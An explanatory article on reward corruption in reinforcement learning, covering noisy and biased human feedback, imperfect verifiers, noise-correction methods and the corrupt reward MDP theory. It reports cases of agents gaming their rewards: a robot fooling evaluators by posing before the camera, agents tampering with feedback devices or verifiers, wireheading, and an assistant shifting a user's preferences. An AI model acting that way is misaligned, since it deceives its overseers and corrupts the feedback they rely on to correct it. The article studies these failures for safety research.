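# Reward Corruption and Systematic Human Feedback Bias in Reinforcement Learning Safety

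## In what ways can a reward signal be wrong?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers have long used it to train game players and robots, and since the early 2020s it has been a standard stage in making language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A high reward often doesn't mean good work, because sensors break, score-keeping programs contain bugs, and people misjudge what they see. An agent trained on wrong rewards gets better at earning them, whether or not its work improves. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) named this the reward corruption problem. The challenge is to learn to optimise the true reward, at least approximately, from reward data that may be corrupt.

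### States, rewards and regret

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, introduces the basic terms with the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F. The *state* is the current temperature, say 65°F. The *actions* are turning the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 at every step when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. One policy is "heater on below 70°F, off otherwise." How fast the room then warms or cools depends on physics that the thermostat can't control. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the system is a Markov decision process (MDP).

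The agent aims for a high *return*, the sum of its rewards over time: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the thermometer reads five degrees high. The agent will learn to hold the room at about 65°F, and its recorded score will be perfect. The *true reward* is the score that the designers intend an outcome to have, and the *observed reward* is the score that the agent receives. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by *regret*, which is the total true reward that the best policy would earn if it knew the environment, minus the total true reward that the agent earns. Over a hundred steps, the thermostat collects an observed reward of about 100 but a true reward of about 0, so its regret is nearly 100. The agent can't calculate its regret because it never observes the true reward.

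### Where rewards come from

In the simplest case, a sensor or a program supplies the reward, and either can fail badly. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the agent found it could score highly by circling in a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. They also imagine a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

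For many tasks nobody can write the scoring program, so a person has to judge. But agents can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far too much for people to score every step by hand. Reinforcement learning from human feedback therefore uses a *reward model*, which learns from human judgements to predict the score a person would give. Its modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a neural network to these choices and trained the agent on the network's predictions, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. For language models, Lambert describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect people's comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them, then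 optimise the language model against the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The user's prompt is the state, and the complete answer is the action, which receives a single score.

An agent trained this way learns from predictions of human evaluators' judgments, not from the judgments themselves. These predictions reproduce the evaluators' mistakes and add new ones.

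The newer alternative is a *verifier*, a program or model that marks an output as correct or incorrect to supply the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers by what they compare an answer with. Some match the final answer against a key, some run the code or check the proof, and some are language models that act as judges. All of them make mistakes. A *false negative* is a correct output that goes unrewarded. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". A *false positive* is a wrong output that earns the reward, and the survey reports judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. Many current models train on both verifiers and reward models. The last stage of the recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that Lambert treats as the best-documented of its type, uses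 verifiers for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

### Sorting errors by what they depend on

Whether a learner can work around a reward error depends on what the error varies with. Sorting these failures by origin, such as faulty hardware, buggy code or human error, is not much use to the learner.

The chance of a *random error* depends only on the true reward. For example, an owner who presses the wrong button one time in ten makes the same share of mistakes whatever the robot has done. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random error for verifiers as error that, given the true reward, is independent of both the question and the model's answer. Researchers usually simulate it by flipping the reward with a fixed probability. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers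 at random.

The definition of random error used here is a little looser than the one in measurement science. The JCGM, the international committee on guides in metrology, defines random error as error that varies unpredictably between repeated measurements, and practitioners generally take its average to be zero. If a verifier passes a fifth of all wrong answers, selected purely by chance, and never fails a right one, it is too generous on average, but its errors still count as random here.

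*State-dependent corruption* comes from the situation the agent is in when it receives feedback. The robot in the shower gets the maximum reward because of where it is standing. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020), from DeepMind, uses an especially simple version. Each state s has a fixed offset c, and feedback with the value d arrives as d + c, whatever the agent has asked about. The paper's example is a button that raises the agent's feedback score. Pressing it moves the agent into a state where the same offset is added to the feedback on every question it might ask.

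With *evaluator bias*, the error depends on what is being judged and recurs whenever someone judges that kind of thing. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, describes an early case. A robot that was supposed to pick things up instead learned to hold its manipulator in the camera's line of sight, so that it appeared to be grasping them, and this fooled the human evaluators. The feedback channel worked properly. The mistake occurred with one kind of clip and always favoured it, so a 10% chance of a random answer does not describe it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. They could do this because they had noticed the error. In the JCGM vocabulary, a known systematic error can be corrected for.

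A program can be a biased evaluator too. In the boat race, the scoring program overrates the lagoon loop every time. However, a fault in a person's judgement is not always evaluator bias. Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns to shift its user's preferences until the user rates everything highly. The distortion is in the user's judgement, but it depends on a situation the assistant created, much as it would if the assistant had pressed the button.

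Gupta and Joshi list four sources of error in training with verifiers. Three are wrong reference answers, faulty extraction of the final answer, and flaws in the checker itself. Errors from these sources mostly recur with the same question or the same style of answer. The fourth is access that lets the model tamper with the verifier or its surroundings.

Metrologists would call both state-dependent corruption and evaluator bias systematic, since the JCGM term covers any error that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements. Telling them apart requires changing the situation while keeping the thing judged the same. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent can't do this because it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the situation and the thing judged always change together. The distinction starts to matter once there is *decoupled feedback*,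 which is feedback about a state or action other than the one the agent is in or takes.

### A house robot, in numbers

A small example distinguishes the cases. Each day, a house robot can clean the floor, which has a true value of 1; sweep the dust under the rug, which is worth 0.2 because the room at least looks tidy; or tamper with the device its owner uses to send feedback, which is worth 0.

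The owner judges cleaning and tampering correctly but always overrates hidden dust by 1. Tampering adds 5 to the next feedback. The robot can learn the owner's real opinion of tampering by asking from another room, where the feedback arrives unaltered, but if it asks about hidden dust, it gets the same wrong answer from every room.

| What the robot does | True reward | Observed reward after doing it | Feedback when it asks from another room |
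|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hides dust under the rug | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Tampers with the device | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Cleaning is the best policy, so the regret per day is 0.8 for hiding dust and 1 for tampering. A robot that ranks the options by observed reward puts tampering first, hiding dust second and cleaning last.

### Why the size of an error is a poor guide

The error of 5 in this example does damage only because one action causes it and the others don't. Suppose instead that the device were miscalibrated and added 5 to every score in every room, while the owner judged everything correctly. The robot would observe 6 for cleaning, 5.2 for hiding and 5 for tampering, so cleaning would still score highest.

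Large random errors are also harmless if there are enough scores to average. Suppose the owner's scores have a standard deviation of 2, more than twice the gap between cleaning and hiding. After 400 scores for each option, the averages are typically off by only about 0.1, so they rank the options correctly. Averaging does not remove the bias about the rug, so hidden dust still averages about 1.2 after 400 scores.

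The bias changes the robot's behavior only if it is larger than the gap between the true rewards for cleaning and hiding dust. If the owner overrated hidden dust by 0.7, it would score 0.9 and the robot would keep cleaning. The robot would switch to hiding dust only if the owner overrated it by more than 0.8.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves which changes to an MDP's reward are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. One may multiply all rewards by a positive factor and shift them by a constant. One may also add a bonus for each move between states, equal to the difference in some "potential" assigned to each state, so that, leaving discounting aside, the bonuses cancel over any round trip. These changes can be of any size. Any other change may make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment. The owner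 in the example gives an extra point when dust goes under the rug and never takes it back. If the owner took the point back when the dust came out, the bonus would be close to the second, harmless kind of change.

A simple error rate is also unreliable because training can change it. An untrained robot might hide dust on one day in a hundred, so the owner would be wrong about 1% of the time. Once the robot has learned that hiding dust earns more reward than cleaning it, the owner is wrong nearly every day, though the owner's judgement hasn't changed. Egashira and colleagues similarly note that a verifier's error rates stay constant when its errors are random but can change when they are systematic, because the model may learn to trigger or avoid them.

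Egashira and colleagues also trained language models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. Performance collapsed when the false positives were asymmetric around the correct answer, but only plateaued too early when they were symmetric, even though the symmetric pattern had a strictly higher error rate. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their wider survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Their conclusion adds some support but is not fully independent, because they took their division into random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues.

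### The question for the guarantees

The best-known proofs in safety research on corrupted rewards concern state-dependent corruption. Everitt et al. and Uesato et al. both prove that, under stated assumptions, an agent with decoupled feedback can learn what it should even though the feedback is false in some situations. In the example of the robot's house, decoupled feedback means asking about the device from another room.

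Everitt and colleagues justify their assumptions by noting that sensory corruption depends on the state the agent is in, not the state it is asking about. They add that irrational humans and mistaken evaluations are "likely better analysed under different assumptions". Uesato and colleagues assume that the evaluator gives accurate feedback. But real evaluators consistently overrate some things, and developers train on their judgements anyway. A guarantee proved for state-dependent corruption may therefore not cover evaluator bias. A robot proven to leave the device alone could still sweep dust under the rug.

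## How much random error can a learner absorb?

Random error is the easiest kind of reward error to tolerate, because a learner can often compensate for it with more data. In simple cases, one can calculate how much more data the learner needs and the point at which extra data stops helping.

### What averaging costs

Suppose the house robot's owner is fair but careless, so each rating is off by a random amount that averages zero. The expected rating is still 1 for cleaning and 0.2 for hiding dust. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so errors that average zero at every step don't change any policy's expected return. The policy with the highest expected true reward therefore also has the highest expected observed reward, however large the errors are.

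The robot can reduce the effect of random error by collecting more ratings. If single ratings have a standard deviation of s and the robot collects n of them for each action, the difference between the two actions' average ratings has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). For s = 1 and n = 20, that is about 0.32. The true gap of 0.8 is two and a half times as large, so the robot ranks the two actions wrongly about 0.6% of the time, assuming roughly normal errors. With 5 ratings per action, it would rank them wrongly about 10% of the time, and with 40, about once in 6,000 comparisons.

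Doubling the noise quadruples the number of ratings the robot needs to tell two options apart, and so does halving the difference in their value. Noise is therefore most likely to make the robot confuse options of nearly equal value, where a wrong choice loses the least value.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

The errors of a verifier that gives only 1 or 0 can't average zero, since it can only overrate a wrong output and only underrate a right one. Say it rewards a fraction a of wrong outputs (the false positive rate) and fails to reward a fraction b of correct ones (the false negative rate). A wrong output then earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b. One formula covers both:

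expected observed reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

The factor 1 − a − b is the Youden index, J. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, J is 0.5, and the average reward is 0.2 for wrong answers and 0.7 for correct ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a real verifier with a J of about 0.5, a language model that judged answers to MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. It accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the correct ones, so its J was about 0.9.

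As long as J is positive, the formula only shifts and shrinks the rewards, which doesn't change the best policy. If one policy answers 60% of questions correctly and another 40%, the verifier in the example gives them average rewards of 0.5 and 0.4. The gap is half its original size, so the learner needs about four times as many samples to detect it. In general, the number of samples needed grows as 1/J². At J = 0, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward, and no amount of data can distinguish them. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average, and extra data makes the learner more likely to settle on the wrong ranking.

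### Correcting for known error rates

A learner that knows a and b can remove the distortion on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted a method from research on mislabelled training data. It replaces an observed reward of 1 with a number x and an observed reward of 0 with a number y, chosen so that the average comes out right whatever the truth is:

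- for a correct output, (1 − b)x + by = 1
- for a wrong output, ax + (1 − a)y = 0

The solution is x = (1 − a)/J and y = −a/J. In the example, x is 1.6 and y is −0.4, so on average a correct answer earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.

The corrected rewards are right on average but more scattered than the raw ones, because their values are 2 apart instead of 1. As J approaches zero, the scatter grows without limit. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, still converges to the best policy with corrected rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows by the familiar factor of 1/J². With more than two reward levels, a table of the probabilities that each level turns into each other level replaces a and b, and the table's determinant replaces J.

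Usually nobody knows the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote. For each action in each state, the agent treats the reward it has seen most often as the true one and counts how often other rewards appeared. On five Atari games, corrections based on these estimates raised average scores over training on the raw rewards by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. The method assumes that the true reward for an action is fixed and that the most frequent observation is correct. If a robot's owner overrated hidden dust every time, the robot would estimate the owner's error rate at zero.

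The correction above has no effect in GRPO, the algorithm used to train the language model DeepSeek R1. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The correction, (observed reward − a)/J, only shifts and rescales the rewards, so this normalisation cancels it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) instead divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the plain correction left accuracy at 75.4%, no better than the 75.7% without any correction. The adjusted correction reached 77.9%, close to the 78.4% of a run with clean rewards.

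They also corrected for the errors of existing reward models, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics but at most 1.5 on code. They set aside a fifth of the training problems to estimate the error rates, and made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. This may be a weakness, because the mistakes a model makes in training may not resemble changed numbers, and a reward model may catch one kind of error more easily than the other.

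In *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative that needs only the false negative rate. They estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck some answers that a rule-based checker rejected. They found that this version learns faster than the unbiased correction and stays stable under heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, the gains over an uncorrected rule-based reward were a modest 1.2 to 2.8 points.

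### Where training ends up

So far, the learner only had to rank a fixed set of options. A language model's outputs change during training, which changes the data it learns from next. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out where this process leads under GRPO.

Let p be the share of bad answers that the model gives to some question. After normalisation, good answers score J/σ higher than bad ones on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. Training shifts probability towards the answers with higher scores, and p changes at the rate

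dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, and σ² = q(1 − q), where q = 1 − b − Jp is the share of answers that earn a reward. The term p²(1 − p)² is zero when all answers are good or all are bad, since the learner then has nothing to compare, so a model that never produces a correct answer can't start learning.

Everything on the right-hand side except J has a fixed sign, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above 0, bad answers disappear. If it is 0, the model only drifts at random, and if it is below 0, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise when J is positive as "rate, not fate", because it slows the model down but doesn't change where it ends up. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the equation gives half the noise-free speed when half the answers are bad, and about a third when one in ten is bad.

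They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs while flipping the verdicts of the unit tests at random. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of the validation problems. These are its results after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
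| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction does change at zero, but the crash at −0.1 may be partly due to the set-up. Answers over the length limit scored zero, which adds false negatives if a failing model writes longer answers. The runs were also too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up with the clean one, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

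There is a theoretical reason to expect that they often won't. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which this experiment left out. The model then settles where the pull of the reward balances that of the penalty. Noise weakens the pull of the reward, so the model settles closer to where it started and gives more bad answers. Rad and colleagues derive this from their equation, and El Mansouri and colleagues separately prove that final accuracy under such a penalty is strictly lower with noise than without. Longer training doesn't help, because noise has moved the point where the model settles.

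*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computing power can make up for noise, by training two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and increasing the number of answers sampled per question. The accuracy gap persisted, and returns to extra computing diminished sharply. This is evidence against the hope that developers can compensate for a poor verifier by spending more on computing. It tests the equation less directly, because the equation concerns training time, and sampling more answers per question mainly reduces random fluctuations around the path the equation describes.

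The two experiments also differ on which error is worse. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues got worse results from false positives, whereas accuracy in the GSM8K runs fell faster with false negatives. The equation suggests how both results could be right. When most answers are bad, a verifier that rewards many of them produces widely varying rewards, which makes σ large and learning slow. A verifier whose only error is missing good answers gives few rewards, so σ is smaller and learning is faster. At the 13% accuracy where the Python runs started, the equation makes learning more than twice as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. Once more than half the answers are good, false negatives slow learning more. False positives should therefore do more harm on hard tasks and false negatives on easy ones. GSM8K is probably the easier task here, since El Mansouri and colleagues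 trained models of similar size to between 66% and 78% on it with clean rewards.

### How much noise models have tolerated

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the most striking tolerance of random error in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that wrong answers to those problems earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40% of problems reversed (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50% (J = 0), training failed.

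Another result from Lv and colleagues doesn't fit the theory. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, fell to 0% on MATH-500 with only 30% of questions flipped. J was still 0.4, so the model should only have learned more slowly. Lv and colleagues attribute the result to its weaker reasoning ability. That can't fully explain it, because El Mansouri and colleagues trained a much smaller Llama at J = 0.1 and it still solved 35% of GSM8K. However, El Mansouri and colleagues used an easier benchmark and flipped the reward for each answer independently.

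Researchers disagree about whether that last difference matters and which kind of flip does more harm. Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single answers to slow training without much effect on the final result. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment by Plesner and colleagues that found the opposite. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best score within 2 points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

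Qwen's scores may not measure tolerance to noise at all. When Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded the model for phrases such as "first I need to", its score peaked at 70.21% before declining. They infer that the model had already learned to reason before this stage and that even wrong answers contain reasoning worth rewarding. Gupta and Joshi point to another possibility, memorization. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from memory when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The same Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the benchmark from completely random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. If a model improves this much on rewards that carry no information, its score under 40% noise is weak evidence of how much information it needs. The failure at 50% noise does show that rewards mattered in Lv and colleagues'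 own runs.

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. Across five small models and several noise levels, uncorrected random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Even at the same error rates (a = 0.2 and b = 0.3) on GSM8K, Qwen3-0.6B lost 8.4 points while Llama-3.2-1B lost 12.7. With the correction, Qwen3-0.6B came within 4 points of its clean result, and Llama-3.2-1B exceeded its own by almost 3. Part of the loss may come from the training set-up, which lacked the usual limit on how far one update can move the model. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring this limit in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

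Noise can also cause harm that doesn't show up in accuracy on the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that in Cai and colleagues' experiments, uncorrected noise in mathematics training cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

All of these experiments draw their errors at random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by Zhu and Kang, instead takes wrong answer keys from the model's own mistakes, which makes the error systematic. Accuracy fell by up to 11.4% as the share of wrong keys grew. According to a summary of the work published by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), earlier studies had found little harm from data that was supposedly 100% wrong because a significant portion of its labels were right.

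### An adversary with a budget

Other theoretical work does not assume that errors are random. It lets an adversary place them wherever they do most harm, but limits their total size. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, where a learner repeatedly chooses among the same few actions in a single state. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) defines the budget, C, as the largest change the adversary makes to any action's reward in each round, summed over all rounds.

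Their algorithm doesn't require C as an input. It runs several copies of a learner and gives some of them only a small random sample of the rounds. A copy that receives one round in C is exposed to about one unit of corruption on average. It learns slowly but reliably, and its results can override those of the faster copies. The resulting bound on regret grows in proportion to C. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues later extended the approach to episodic reinforcement learning, in which the task restarts after a fixed number of steps and the adversary may also interfere with how the environment responds. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022) then lowered the bound to roughly √T + C for T episodes.

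Some dependence on C is unavoidable. Suppose an adversary swaps the house robot's ratings for cleaning and hiding dust, which uses 0.8 units of its budget each day. The robot can't distinguish this house from one where the ratings are accurate and hiding dust really is better. A robot that would do well in that other house must therefore hide dust on most days in this one. With a budget of 80, the adversary can keep swapping the ratings for 100 days, and the robot's regret comes to nearly 80.

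Bounds like these are useful when C grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the adversary can corrupt a constant fraction of the feedback, C grows as fast as T, and the bound on average loss never shrinks towards zero. The owner who always overrates hidden dust by 1 adds 1 to C every day, so C equals T. The bound doesn't rule out a robot that hides dust every day, because its regret would be only 0.8T.

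### Does tolerance of wrong labels extend to human error?

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained image classifiers on handwritten digits. They added 100 random labels for each correct one, and the networks still classified over 90% of test digits correctly. Some optimists about human feedback have argued from this that biased ratings should also reduce performance only slightly, because a network that can learn from one correct label among a hundred random ones should tolerate a human rater's occasional mistakes.

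The network could still learn because the correct label was still the most common one. For each image, 100 random labels give each of the ten digits about ten, and the clean label raises the correct digit's count to about eleven. The network outputs the label to which it assigns the highest probability, so this narrow lead is enough if there is plenty of data.

Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the wrong labels towards one easily confused digit, but never made that label more common than the right one. Accuracy was near 90% when the right label was slightly more common and dropped to about 50% when the two were equally common. If the wrong label were more common, a network that learned its data well would answer wrongly nearly every time.

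The optimists are right that a network can largely ignore errors that stay in the minority, even when they follow a pattern. Such errors include the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for. But the robot's owner overrates hidden dust every time, so the robot never receives a correct rating for it. An untrained robot rarely hides dust, so most of the owner's ratings are correct and overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The correct rating has to be the most common one for each kind of outcome the agent can bring about, not just across all ratings together.

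## How is corruption that depends on the agent's state modelled?

Everitt and colleagues extended the Markov decision process with a function that describes how each state distorts the reward. They used it to study what a learner can do when it can't remove the error by averaging, as with the robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower.

### The corrupt reward MDP

A *corrupt reward MDP* (CRMDP) has six parts, (S, A, R, T, Ṙ, C):

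- S, A and R are finite sets of states, actions and possible rewards. All rewards lie between 0 and 1.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.
- Ṙ is the true reward function, which assigns a true reward to each state.
- C is the corruption function. It takes a state and a true reward and returns the observed reward.

In state s, the agent observes the reward C(s, Ṙ(s)). If s is not corrupt, C returns the true reward unchanged. The agent knows which state it is in and can base its actions on everything it has observed so far, but it never sees Ṙ or C. Defining rewards on states instead of actions loses little generality, because a state can include a record of the last action.

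In the shower example, C returns 1 when the robot is in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward everywhere else. In the boat race, C raises the observed reward on the lagoon loop, where the true reward is 0. Everitt and colleagues also consider *wireheading*, in which an intelligent agent hijacks its reward channel and gives itself the maximum reward. The corrupt states are then those where the agent controls the channel. These three failures have different causes, but C represents only where the observed reward differs from the true reward, and by how much.

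The designers don't know C either, so they have to judge a policy across a class of CRMDPs, any of which might describe the real world. A policy's *worst-case regret* is its highest regret in any member of the class.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Without some limit on corruption, no policy does well by this standard. Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class includes every true reward function and every corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of any policy is then at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

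1. Take any world, with true rewards Ṙ and corruption C. In its mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 − Ṙ(s), and the corruption function undoes this reversal: C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The mirror world is in the class because the class contains all such functions.
2. The observed reward in the mirror world is C⁻(s, 1 − Ṙ(s)) = C(s, Ṙ(s)), the same as in the original. A policy therefore receives the same observations in both worlds and acts the same way.
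3. Say the policy earns an expected true return of G over t steps in the original world. It earns t − G in the mirror world, because the two true rewards add up to 1 at every step.
4. Let M be the most that any policy can earn in the original world, and m the least. The most that any policy can earn in the mirror world is then t − m.
5. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
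6. M − m is the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Choosing the world where this gap is largest gives the result.

For example, suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and spends 70 of its 100 steps in the shower. Its regret is 30 if the readings are right and 70 if they are swapped. The robot can't do better in one case without doing worse in the other. Its best option is to split its time equally, which gives a regret of 50 either way.

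Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true rewards. But the proof suggests that assuming corruption is rare could help. If a state is not corrupt in one world, it must be corrupt in the mirror world, where the corruption function has to reverse its reward. A world with few corrupt states therefore has a mirror world in which most states are corrupt, and an agent that knows corruption is rare can rule out that mirror world.

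### Limited corruption and easy environments

Under the *limited-corruption assumption*, the designers know a (possibly empty) set of safe states that are not corrupt, such as those in which the robot is back in the lab. At most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt, but nobody knows which ones.

Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that the observed reward never differs from the true reward by more than some small amount. This assumption may seem more natural, but all their examples violate it.

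They also define an *easy environment*, which must meet three conditions:

- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it can't fall into a trap.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- Good states are common. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them, for example, must have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

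The third condition excludes problems where the only good state is corrupt and looks as worthless as all the others. Real tasks often break these conditions, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent usually can't stay in whichever state it likes. The conditions serve mainly to strengthen a negative result, because if an agent fails even in an easy environment, the difficulty of the environment can't explain the failure.

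### Six rooms, two of them corrupt

Everitt and colleagues prove such a result in their Theorem 16 for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which maximises observed reward, and a Bayesian agent, which treats observed reward as evidence about true reward. Even when both assumptions hold and only two states are corrupt, each agent can have a long-run average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of risky states.

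Take six rooms. The robot can walk from any room to any other in one step, or stay where it is, and it knows that at most two rooms are corrupt. It visits every room and observes the rewards in the second column. The other columns show two worlds that would produce these readings:

| Room | Observed reward | True reward if no room is corrupt | True reward if rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
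| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 4 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

Both worlds are easy environments. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in room 6. If rooms 1 and 6 are corrupt, it earns a true reward of 1/6 per step, while the best policy stays in room 1 and earns 1. Its average regret is 1 − 1/6 = 5/6, the highest possible here because no room has a true reward below 1/6. With a hundred rooms and only two corrupt, the average regret could be 0.99.

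Everitt and colleagues saw the same failure in a simulation on a 25-tile grid. One goal tile had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Over 100 runs of a million steps, Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, averaging an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of less than 0.01. Adding three more goal tiles made no real difference.

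### Why being Bayesian does not help

The Bayesian agent seems better placed to handle corruption. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible world, and updates these probabilities as it observes rewards. It then goes wherever it expects the highest true reward rather than the highest reading, so it would avoid room 6 if it thought that room was corrupt.

But after one visit to each room, the agent has nothing left to learn, because further visits repeat the same readings. Both worlds in the table predict exactly those readings, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged from the prior.

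If the agent's prior favours accurate readings, it picks room 6 and can suffer the regret of 5/6. If it instead distrusts perfect scores and picks room 5, its regret can again be 5/6, because the same readings are possible in a world where room 5 is worth 1/6 and room 1 is worth 1. If it picks room 1, the readings may all be correct, in which case it has chosen the worst room. The proof requires the agent to have a single favourite room after seeing them all. This holds for almost every prior, although some very symmetric ones leave ties.

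Worst-case regret is arguably too harsh a standard. If the agent believes that room 6 is corrupt in one world out of a thousand, and this is accurate, it will rarely lose anything by going there. On average over its own prior, no policy earns more true reward. But the agent's success then depends on assumptions that its observations can't check. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about Bayesian methods in general. These methods need a *likelihood*, the probability of each possible piece of feedback given the true reward. The designers have to choose it in advance, because the agent never observes true rewards and so can't learn it from data. Many common choices also assume that feedback relates to true reward in the same way in every state, which excludes state-dependent corruption.

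Safe rooms don't help either of these agents, because visiting one reveals only that room's reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore turn to agents with decoupled feedback, which can learn about one room's reward while in another, and to quantilising agents, which avoid committing to a single room.

### What the model leaves out

Everitt and colleagues list three situations that their model doesn't cover, one of which is a hidden state. In their model, the robot in the shower knows where it is. If steam on its camera made the shower look like the kitchen, the robot would attribute the high reward to the kitchen.

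C always treats the same state in the same way, so it also cannot directly represent corruption that changes over time, perhaps because of the agent's own actions. For example, a robot that breaks its owner's feedback device may distort every reward it receives from then on. Designers can partly get around this by treating "kitchen with the device intact" and "kitchen with the device broken" as separate states. But six rooms then become twelve states, six of them corrupt, so one breakable device is enough to exceed a small limit on the number of corrupt states.

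Corruption budgets in bandit research allow corruption to change over time. In *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), the budget is the number of rounds in which an adversary may replace both the rewards and the information about the situation that the learner sees. A robot that stays in one corrupt room would eventually exceed any fixed budget, even though that room is only one corrupt state in a CRMDP. An owner who overrates hidden dust every day would also exceed it.

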